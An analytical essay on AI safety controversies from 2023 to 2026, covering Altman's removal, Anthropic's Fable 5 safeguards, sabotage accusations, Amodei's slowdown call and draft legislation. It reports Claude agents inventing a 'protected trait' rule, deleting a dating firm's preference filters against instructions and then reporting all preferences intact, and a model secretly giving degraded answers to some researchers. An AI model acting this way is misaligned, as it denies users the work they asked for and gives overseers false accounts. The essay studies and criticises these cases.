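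Critics did not force OpenAI to reverse the staged release of GPT-2, which it finished roughly as planned. Developers also remained willing to withhold models. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a service it controlled, and Google later kept LaMDA to itself. Keeping models closed did give some people a reason to copy them, and Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open alternatives to GPT-3. But GPT-3 was also a commercial product, and academics would have wanted an open version whatever reason OpenAI gave for keeping it closed.

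The suspicion that developers were seeking publicity lasted longest. In 2026, Altman called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing," the same accusation researchers had made against OpenAI in 2019.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no other reason and no examples. Most employees learned of the dismissal from the announcement, and Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only shortly before the public did.

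Emmett Shear, whom OpenAI's nonprofit board briefly appointed to replace Altman, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. An outside law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. In sworn testimony from 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for other directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Many people had assumed that the dispute was about safety because the board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, Sutskever was known to worry about superintelligence, and Altman had objected to Toner's part in *Decoding Intentions*.

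Toner's later account partly reconciles the two versions. She said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors can't supervise safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them, whether or not they disagree with him about safety. The board did not mention AI risk when it removed Altman, so it is doubtful whether the removal counts as a safety measure, but it matters here because so many people took it for one.

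More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the decision. Employees had several reasons to sign: many were loyal to Altman, nobody had explained the decision to them, and a planned share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

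Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign, so the revolt was not against safety research. Some outsiders did extend their criticism from the board to its ideas. The investor Vinod Khosla, for example, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, and warned that it could delay AI's benefits. But losing allies probably hurt safety advocates inside the company more than any change of opinion did. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

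The board wanted to be able to oversee Altman, but his removal left OpenAI with fewer directors willing to do so, and by that measure it defeated its own aim. Keeping him may not have worked much better. The board had been unable to agree on new members for months, and Altman was reportedly trying to push Toner out, so the directors who dismissed him might soon have lost their majority anyway. They would probably have done better to explain their decision. If employees had read Sutskever's memo that weekend, they might still have wanted Altman back, but fewer would have had to guess why he was dismissed.

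### What Anthropic disclosed about Fable 5

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 with the model on 9 June 2026. The card is 319 pages long, according to Goldman, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* locates the passage that caused the backlash on page 13. The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* reproduces the passage in full. The restriction covered the systems that train large language models and the design of chips for them. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

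The company named three methods that would make Fable 5's answers worse without blocking them. It could rewrite the user's prompt before the model processed it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour).

Press reports disagree about how secret the restriction was. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card and wrote there that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the restriction "wasn't disclosed in the model's documentation" and that Fable 5 quietly passed requests to a weaker model. Anyone who read page 13 of the system card knew that some answers would be worse than they should be, but users could not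 tell whether theirs were among them.

If Claude gives a researcher poor help without disclosing it, that can be worse than a refusal, because the experiment may fail and the researcher may abandon a good idea instead of seeking help elsewhere. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried academics could no longer measure how good the model was. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge "categorically misaligned", which is the kind of behaviour that safety researchers try to prevent.

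Anthropic had a reason to prefer secrecy, since people who see that they have triggered a filter can reword their request until they get past it. But this advantage depends on the people targeted not reading the system card, and frontier developers were among the people most likely to read it.

Anthropic announced the visible version of the restriction on the evening of 10 June, and its revised *System Card* (2026) has a changelog entry for it dated 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal that states its category, unless they choose an automatic fallback. Anthropic apologised but kept the restriction, and it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters, as Goldman reported.

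According to the revised card, Anthropic interviewed Claude models about the hidden safeguards before the launch, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, raised several concerns. Early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which led to what Anthropic called "apparent distress". The company says it had resolved the central concerns by launch and that Mythos 5 prefers the visible version. Most outside researchers, who might have raised the same concerns, first heard of the safeguards when the card came out.

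### Ball's argument and Anthropic's defence

Dean Ball called the policy "shockingly hostile" and thought it made people readier to believe that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. If he was right, it weakened the case for letting labs cooperate. Labs that want to slow down together or agree on common safeguards are asking for permission to restrain competition, and officials will allow that only if they believe the safety reasons are genuine. Anthropic had justified Fable 5's hidden limits on safety grounds, and the limits applied to people who might build rival models. An official who knew this could reasonably ask what several labs might do together under the same justification. That doubt would make cooperation harder for every lab, including those that had nothing to do with the decision.

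Anthropic defended the limits by citing its fear of speeding up less careful developers, but added in the revised card that it remained "uncertain about the severity of these risks". That admission is honest, but a risk of uncertain severity is a modest basis for secretly giving paying customers worse answers. Anthropic also did not help its case by calling the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the revised card.

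Some people began to generalise at once. In the week of the launch, The Digger asked whether companies could also secretly make a model perform worse while a customer was using it to trade shares or investigate something. In July, *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, found that critics, including some Trump administration officials, saw Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as part of an effort to hinder competitors. More than 70 companies signed a letter supporting such models, and Anthropic was one of the few notable AI companies that did not.

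This is close to what Ball predicted, but Fable 5 was only one of its causes. In April Anthropic had released Claude Design, which competed with products from its partner Figma. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* relays a report that Anthropic had recruited Figma as a partner weeks before the launch and then greatly expanded the tool's features. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, complained that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid", a phrase OpenAI's board had used about Altman. After that, two months before Fable 5, some founders turned in earnest to cheaper open-weight models. Other customers disliked a new rule that let Anthropic keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

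The officials were also reacting to Anthropic's statements on open-weight models, not to the hidden limits. Fable 5 probably made it easier for them to be suspicious, but it would be hard to show that it changed anyone's vote on a safety measure.

### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In late November, developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning work. On 26 November, an artist known as Astropulse compared two models for generating pixel art. The one built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. The next day, Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, said Claude had secretly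 made the company's matching system ignore members' preferences about skin tone.

Keeper's case is the best documented. In October its staff told Claude to test every preference about looks and to keep each one unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. Within a couple of hours, one of Claude's helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another had added skin tone to the exclusions. Two days later Claude's review agent said that a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. In November Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was in place. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Someone who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences.

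If Keeper's logs are accurate, Claude disobeyed clear instructions and then misreported what it had done. That is a serious failure, but not evidence of deliberate sabotage. The claim that Claude acted "secretly" is also doubtful. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told an engineer "the fix drops those preferences" and had noted the change in the summary for reviewers. Kozloski replied that no human reads every line at a company that ships about a million lines a week.

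The other evidence is weaker:

- Kozloski found the problem by asking Neon, a rival company's model, whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Another developer told Neon to find where Claude had put up "arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". An auditor with those instructions will probably find something.
- Anthropic says that Astropulse's comparison was not side by side, because the Neon session started from Claude's work. If so, Neon may have benefited from what Claude had already done.
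- A mobile game developer blamed Claude for 58 harmful policies in his game. His own audit attributed about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to teammates or unbuilt defaults.
- One user got Claude to write that the Keeper incident was "sabotage of that user, full stop". The entrepreneur Drew Breunig answered that a chatbot will apologise even for a decision that was justified, according to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*.

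The June restriction can't explain Keeper's trouble. It covered frontier AI development in Fable 5, but Keeper's code matched couples and listed Claude Opus 5.5 as its co-author.

Edwin Arbus, from Anthropic's communications team, said that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" and blamed overcaution. On long tasks, Arbus said, Claude can become too attached to rules it has made up. This explanation fits the Keeper logs well, since one agent invented a rule and later agents treated it as settled, but it doesn't explain why Claude told a manager that nothing was missing.

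Although Anthropic denies the charge, Playtech reports that the company has separately acknowledged using training to limit some of Fable 5.2's abilities that could speed up AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the evaluation group METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. He speculates that Anthropic may have weakened the model to keep it below a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says that the limits do not affect ordinary programming, and that making a model less capable is different from damaging a customer's project. The distinction is sound, but a user whose training run has gone badly can't easily tell which has happened, because nothing notifies them when the model lacks a skill.

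A better test would give Claude and its rivals the same starting code, for both AI research and ordinary software, and have people grade the results without knowing which model wrote them. If Claude did worse only on AI research, that might still reflect the limits Anthropic has disclosed. Showing sabotage would require further evidence, such as faults that Claude could recognise in other people's code but kept adding to the AI research projects.

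### How much June contributed

Users suspected Anthropic of weakening its models long before Fable 5. In 2024 they complained that Claude had become dumber, and Anthropic said it had changed nothing (The Decoder, *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, 2024). In 2025 some users suspected deliberate throttling, but Anthropic traced the problem to bugs and said it "never intentionally" degrades quality (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, 2025). So some accusations would probably have appeared in November 2026 regardless of what happened in June.

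But after June, Anthropic could no longer give the answer it had given in 2025. Arbus had to admit, in the same post as the denial, that the company had run hidden safeguards against some AI research for about two days. That restriction was still damaging Anthropic's credibility more than five months afterwards. Users were passing around the original system card, which was still on Anthropic's website, as proof that Claude sabotages people. Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, wrote that it was "really hard to trust you guys given you've done this in the past".

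It is less clear that safety measures in general lost support. Pietro Schirano, one of the accusers, built a tool that sends his work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead. Those companies also restrict their models, so he had lost faith in Anthropic rather than in safeguards. Verdon asked for independent audits to show that Claude does not sabotage research, and safety advocates have requested such audits for years. Some developers, however, had begun to treat almost any caution by Claude as hostile, including privacy rules and limits on resource use. That is closer to backlash, although their products had broken and they would have been angry anyway.

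### Concealment, restriction or rivalry

Fable 5's safeguards differed in whether users could see them and whether they targeted Anthropic's competitors. One blocks distillation, the training of another model on Claude's answers.

| Safeguard | Aimed at rivals? | Visible? | Reaction in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and cybersecurity | No | Yes | Complaints that it blocked too much |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | None from the critics Goldman quoted |
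| Frontier AI development, first version | Yes | No | An outcry, and a reversal the next day |
| Frontier AI development, second version | Yes | Yes | Milder complaints |

The visible biology and cybersecurity filters clearly interrupted far more people than the hidden limits did, so they should have caused the most anger if people mainly objected to losing access. Understanding AI was downgraded to the weaker model when it asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" On one coding benchmark, according to Anthropic's system card, 20.9% of attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the unrestricted Mythos 5. The hidden limits were supposed to affect about 0.03% of traffic, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal rate because a benchmark doesn't reflect ordinary use.

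The two versions of the AI development safeguard make a better comparison, because both covered the same kind of work and protected Anthropic from the same competitors. The main change was that users could see the second version, and most of the anger went away. The apology probably helped, and online outrage fades quickly anyway. Still, concealment looks like the main cause of the June outcry. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, even Mowshowitz, who accepted the restriction, called hiding it a serious mistake.

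Rivalry explains much of the remaining criticism. Willison welcomed the visible version but thought it would be much better to drop the restriction. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told reporters that Anthropic seemed to be saying "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research". An on-screen notice does not address that complaint. Rivalry also explains why people so readily believed the worst about the hidden version, since a company that competes with its customers has an obvious reason to give them bad advice.

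Making a filter visible also has a practical benefit, because users can report its mistakes. Fable 5 was answering the question about protein normally within days. In November Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the hidden limits had wrongly weakened an answer about cancer research, the researcher would have seen no block to report.

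## How acting alone can weaken later rules

Customers who disliked Fable 5's hidden limits could switch to another company's model, but nobody can opt out of a decision about how fast the whole industry develops AI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that the industry should slow down and committed Anthropic to taking the first step without waiting for others. Critics soon asked what gave him the right to set the pace. This question matters for safety because his plan depends on legislators passing rules and rivals obeying them, and both may resist what looks like one company's scheme.

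### A right to decide

In political theory, legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. In the 1990s, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of legitimacy in his writing about the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from participation, as when people accept a law because they elected the legislators who passed it. Output legitimacy comes from results, as when people accept a decision because it solves a problem they share. A central bank relies mostly on output legitimacy, although an elected government gave it the job.

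AI companies also appeal to results to justify their role, but nobody appointed them to it. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They found that the companies use their expertise, ethics and internal committees to present themselves as essential stewards of AI. In one of the documents, however, Google conceded that companies should not set the standards alone for uses of AI that could transform society, because delegating such decisions to them "would be undemocratic".

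In a 2006 article on global institutions such as the World Trade Organization, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for bodies that no electorate directly controls. Democratic states must continue to consent to such a body. The body must also respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and live up to its own goals and procedures. Outsiders must have enough information to check and challenge it. No democratic state has consented to let an AI company set limits for the whole industry. Anthropic would also struggle to show that it lives up to its own procedures, because it withdrew its promise to pause.

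A company can be correct about the dangers of AI, and convince everyone that it is correct, without gaining any authority over its rivals. Similarly, a surgeon has no right to operate on a conscious patient without asking, even if the surgeon has chosen the best operation and described its risks honestly.

The argument that acting alone weakens later rules has four premises:

1. A company that sets limits alone has no accepted right to do so.
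2. Observers suspect that the limits serve the company's interests.
3. They extend this suspicion to public rules that resemble the company's proposals.
4. Those rules then become harder to pass or enforce.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made him fear that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not want companies to stop training models.

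Dario Amodei's plan began with evaluators from groups such as METR working inside every frontier company. Anthropic promised to let them in immediately, with desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its own risk staff, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

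Only the promise about evaluators was unilateral, and it bound no one but Anthropic. A company needs no special authority to restrict itself. Even David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and often criticises Anthropic, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). So the first premise holds only for limits on other people.

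The objection to acting alone may apply more strongly to building AI than to slowing it down. If Amodei is right about the danger, every company that trains a more capable model exposes people to a risk they never accepted. Slowing down imposes much less on others. But the September critics mostly questioned Amodei's right to slow AI down, and few asked whether anyone had the right to speed it up.

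Dario Amodei's rivals were unusually supportive. Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman's promise is good evidence that one company's commitment can spread without a law, though he said OpenAI had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks. Musk's endorsement is weaker evidence, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

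### Suspicion of self-interest

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for almost a year. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he said that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Jones (2025), *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). He objected to Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's disclosure law, and said that exaggerated warnings were hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, Amodei replied that the law covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply, since a company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them.

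Sacks repeated the charge after the September essay. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he suspected Amodei of trying to lock in an early lead with rules that would hold back newer rivals. He also said the companies were afraid of lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he was right about their fear of lawsuits, liability law was already making them more careful, which is useful whatever their motives.

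Other executives were just as suspicious. Shortly before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said AI labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the companies' proposed cooperation "a cartel by any other name". Huang would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Gomez competes with the companies he criticised. Amodei has interests at stake too, but that doesn't make any of the three wrong.

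President Trump gave a different reason for distrust. He called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought regulation would protect the leading companies from competition, while Trump thought it could destroy them. The same rules can't do both, so some of this hostility probably came from a general dislike of regulation rather than an analysis of what Anthropic would gain.

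In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes a more careful objection. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, that its proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf concludes that the AI industry should not shape its own regulation even if its leaders have good intentions, so Anthropic can't answer him by proving that it is sincere.

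### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, to slow down, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

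The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. But in a passage quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they say that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety. The suit is therefore close to a legal version of the first premise, brought by people who say they want AI to be safe.

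The suit's factual basis looks thin, because executives can publicly endorse a goal without agreeing on a speed. But it could discourage companies from discussing safety. The plaintiffs cite *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) as an early sign of coordination. In that July letter, employees of frontier labs asked the American government for help. If a public request like that can become evidence of a conspiracy, company lawyers will advise their colleagues to say less.

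Amodei had foreseen some of this and asked the government to mediate between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought OpenAI need not wait for a waiver. He was right about admitting evaluators, which OpenAI can do without asking anyone. Amodei was right about an agreement between rivals to limit the rate of progress, which is much riskier under antitrust law. The distrust that Dean Ball feared after Fable 5 would also make a waiver harder to get.

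### Voluntary safety work as a substitute for law

Trust in companies can also weaken later rules, because legislators who think companies are handling the danger well may see no need for a law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques in this way. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how developers of file-sharing software tried to get around copyright law. In that account, a company can reduce the burden of law by avoiding existing rules or influencing future ones. Encryption, for instance, can protect users' privacy and also help a company argue that data laws do not apply.

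Model evaluations are their main example of influencing future rules. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also as too new to support detailed laws. In 2024, for example, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of evaluations was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". He was writing about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that later failed. Both claims can be true, since a rough test may be good enough for a cautious company but a poor basis for fines. But together they favour leaving the matter to companies for now, and it is hard to say when the science will be mature enough for detailed laws.

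Yew and Judge compare company statements with the legal effects a technique could have. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and they do not show that voluntary evaluations led any legislature to pass a weaker law. Their closest example of an outcome is the European Union's AI Act. Google asked lawmakers to exempt open-source software, and the final law partly exempted it. But many open-source developers wanted the same exemption, so we can't tell how much Google's request mattered.

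The study by De and colleagues has similar limits. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each. They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but seldom made clear who would answer for harm. The companies also wanted a say in how governments regulate them. Anthropic, for example, wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The study is useful evidence of how companies claim authority, but weak evidence of whether anyone accepts the claim, because the researchers studied the documents and not their readers. They also finished collecting documents in July 2025, more than a year before Amodei asked for limits on the speed of progress.

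Remarks by House Speaker Mike Johnson are better evidence that voluntary action can displace law. The day after Amodei's essay, Johnson said he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, and that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Sacks's advice to go ahead and slow down also made a law seem unnecessary. Johnson would probably have opposed a law anyway, but Anthropic's voluntary step let him present inaction as confidence in the companies.

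A company that acts alone could lose some legislators' support for later rules because they distrust it, and lose others' because they think it has already solved the problem. These would probably be different legislators, since one who thinks Anthropic is faking the danger is unlikely to be reassured by its safeguards.

### SB 53 and the leaked bill

California's SB 53 is good evidence against the argument that acting alone weakens later rules. Frontier companies had been publishing safety policies voluntarily since 2023, and the law made this mandatory. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill's other main requirements are that large developers would have to disclose their risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days, give the authorities confidential internal assessments and follow rules that protect whistleblowers. Violations could lead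 to fines.

Anthropic was the only major AI company that openly supported the bill. Sacks accused it of regulatory capture for doing so, but only after California had enacted the law. Voluntary policies seem to have helped legislators by showing that the requirements were practical. California may have copied what companies were already doing partly because they would not accept anything stricter, as the failure of SB 1047 the year before suggests. Even so, a company can drop a voluntary policy much more easily than it can ignore a law.

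The bill that Anthropic later drafted for Congress got a much worse reception. Politico revealed on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing it to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need a judge's order, and no other agency could halt a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not block models over harms such as AI-powered fraud.

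The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That was awkward for Anthropic. Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025) reported that the company had lobbied against a federal override of state AI laws in May 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Amodei had also said that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

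Many safety advocates were angry. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the country would give up important state laws in return for some transparency but little enforcement. He thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from that summer, on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He added that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse those two powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because the government had blacklisted it in February and ordered it in June to withdraw two models.

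Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that a federal override was justified only if it came with a very strong national standard, but he added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a safety law that constrained neither state nor federal regulators. He promised to revise the wording so that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, did not think the promise addressed the main problem.

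The leak made people more suspicious of Anthropic, but apparently not of similar rules from other sources. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a similar but stronger bill, and used the comparison to argue for the Act. The third premise predicts the opposite. However, these critics already wanted regulation, and the argument is mainly about people who are undecided.

Opinion polls suggest that distrust of companies often goes along with support for regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. A similar share worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much, but about six in ten also doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. These totals don't show what causes what, and they predate the events of 2026. Researchers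 could better test the third premise by describing the duties in SB 53 to randomly chosen groups of voters, telling one group that Anthropic had proposed them, another that academics had, and a third nothing about their origin. If support were lower only in the group told about Anthropic, that would be real evidence for the premise.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that America was ahead of China and should stay there. Johnson objected for the same reason. Both objected more to the slowdown than to Amodei's right to propose it, and they would probably have objected to the same plan from a university.

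The order of events also counts against the fourth premise. In May 2025 the administration was already trying to stop states from regulating AI, and its staff were angry with Anthropic for lobbying against that effort. Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture came five months later. The administration opposed new rules before it became suspicious of Anthropic, and it became suspicious partly because the company supported those rules. The suspicion gave officials another argument but does not seem to have changed their policy.

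The White House still took up part of Amodei's plan. By the end of November it had published its Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Amodei is not a neutral source, and an accord is weaker than a law. Further security failures that autumn may also have done more than his essay to persuade officials. But the White House would presumably have avoided the idea if Anthropic's support had made it unacceptable in Washington.

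Chinese officials and state media also reacted angrily, but for a different reason. Amodei had called for global cooperation while supporting continued American restrictions on advanced chip sales to China and warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. China's foreign ministry dismissed the warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports. Xiang Ligang, an industry commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*.

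*China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This is a complaint about input legitimacy, because China had no part in writing rules it was supposed to follow. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone. Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So the essay did not prevent cooperation, but it made it easy for Chinese critics to describe AI safety as American trade policy. Amodei could have avoided this only by leaving out the chip restrictions, which he considers essential to safety.

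### What the remedies supply

Some proposed remedies would help outsiders check what companies do. Others would give someone an accepted right to decide what companies should do.

| Remedy | Does it verify what companies do? | Does it supply an accepted right to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators whom a company invites | Partly, while the company lets them stay | No |
| Evaluators whom a law requires | Yes, if they are independent and have enough staff | Only through the law behind them |
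| Legislation | Only if it provides for inspections | Yes |
| An antitrust waiver or guidance | No | No, it only permits companies to talk |
| Public participation | No | Yes, if the result binds companies |

Embedded evaluators can tell the public whether a company has kept its promises, but not whether those were the right promises, because neither the company's rivals nor the public chose the evaluators or the standards. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that monitoring rarely works without the threat of serious fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff at the next desk, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's investors paid them more, they would be less independent. He compared them instead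 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

The leaked draft would have solved part of this problem by requiring evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours, and by barring companies from tying evaluators' pay to their findings. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. Yew and Judge point to the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. Funding evaluators through a levy on all frontier companies, and having a public body assign them, would remove most of that incentive.

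Legislation can supply a right to decide because voters can replace the legislators who pass it. It works best as a minimum that companies and states may exceed. A federal law that overrides stricter state laws also sets a maximum, which is why that part of Anthropic's draft caused so much trouble. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a company that creates a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak rules for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. Suitable standards for both make it safer and better, because each can count on the other to do its share. This supports regulating frontier developers directly, as SB 53 and Anthropic's draft both do.

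Amodei's proposals in November went further than the draft. He wanted legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. A month earlier, Cimino had said the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Anthropic has begun following some of the principles voluntarily, for instance by delaying its next training run. Companies can test a rule this way before legislators write it, but legislators still need to hear from people who would have chosen different rules.

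An antitrust waiver would let companies discuss safety without fear of prosecution, but it would give them no authority over companies that refused to join. Guidance would offer less protection. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but its answer does not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing. Hassabis has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would work with federal agencies. Unless a law gave that body its powers, it would also lack authority over companies that refused to join, and Gomez would presumably call it a cartel too.

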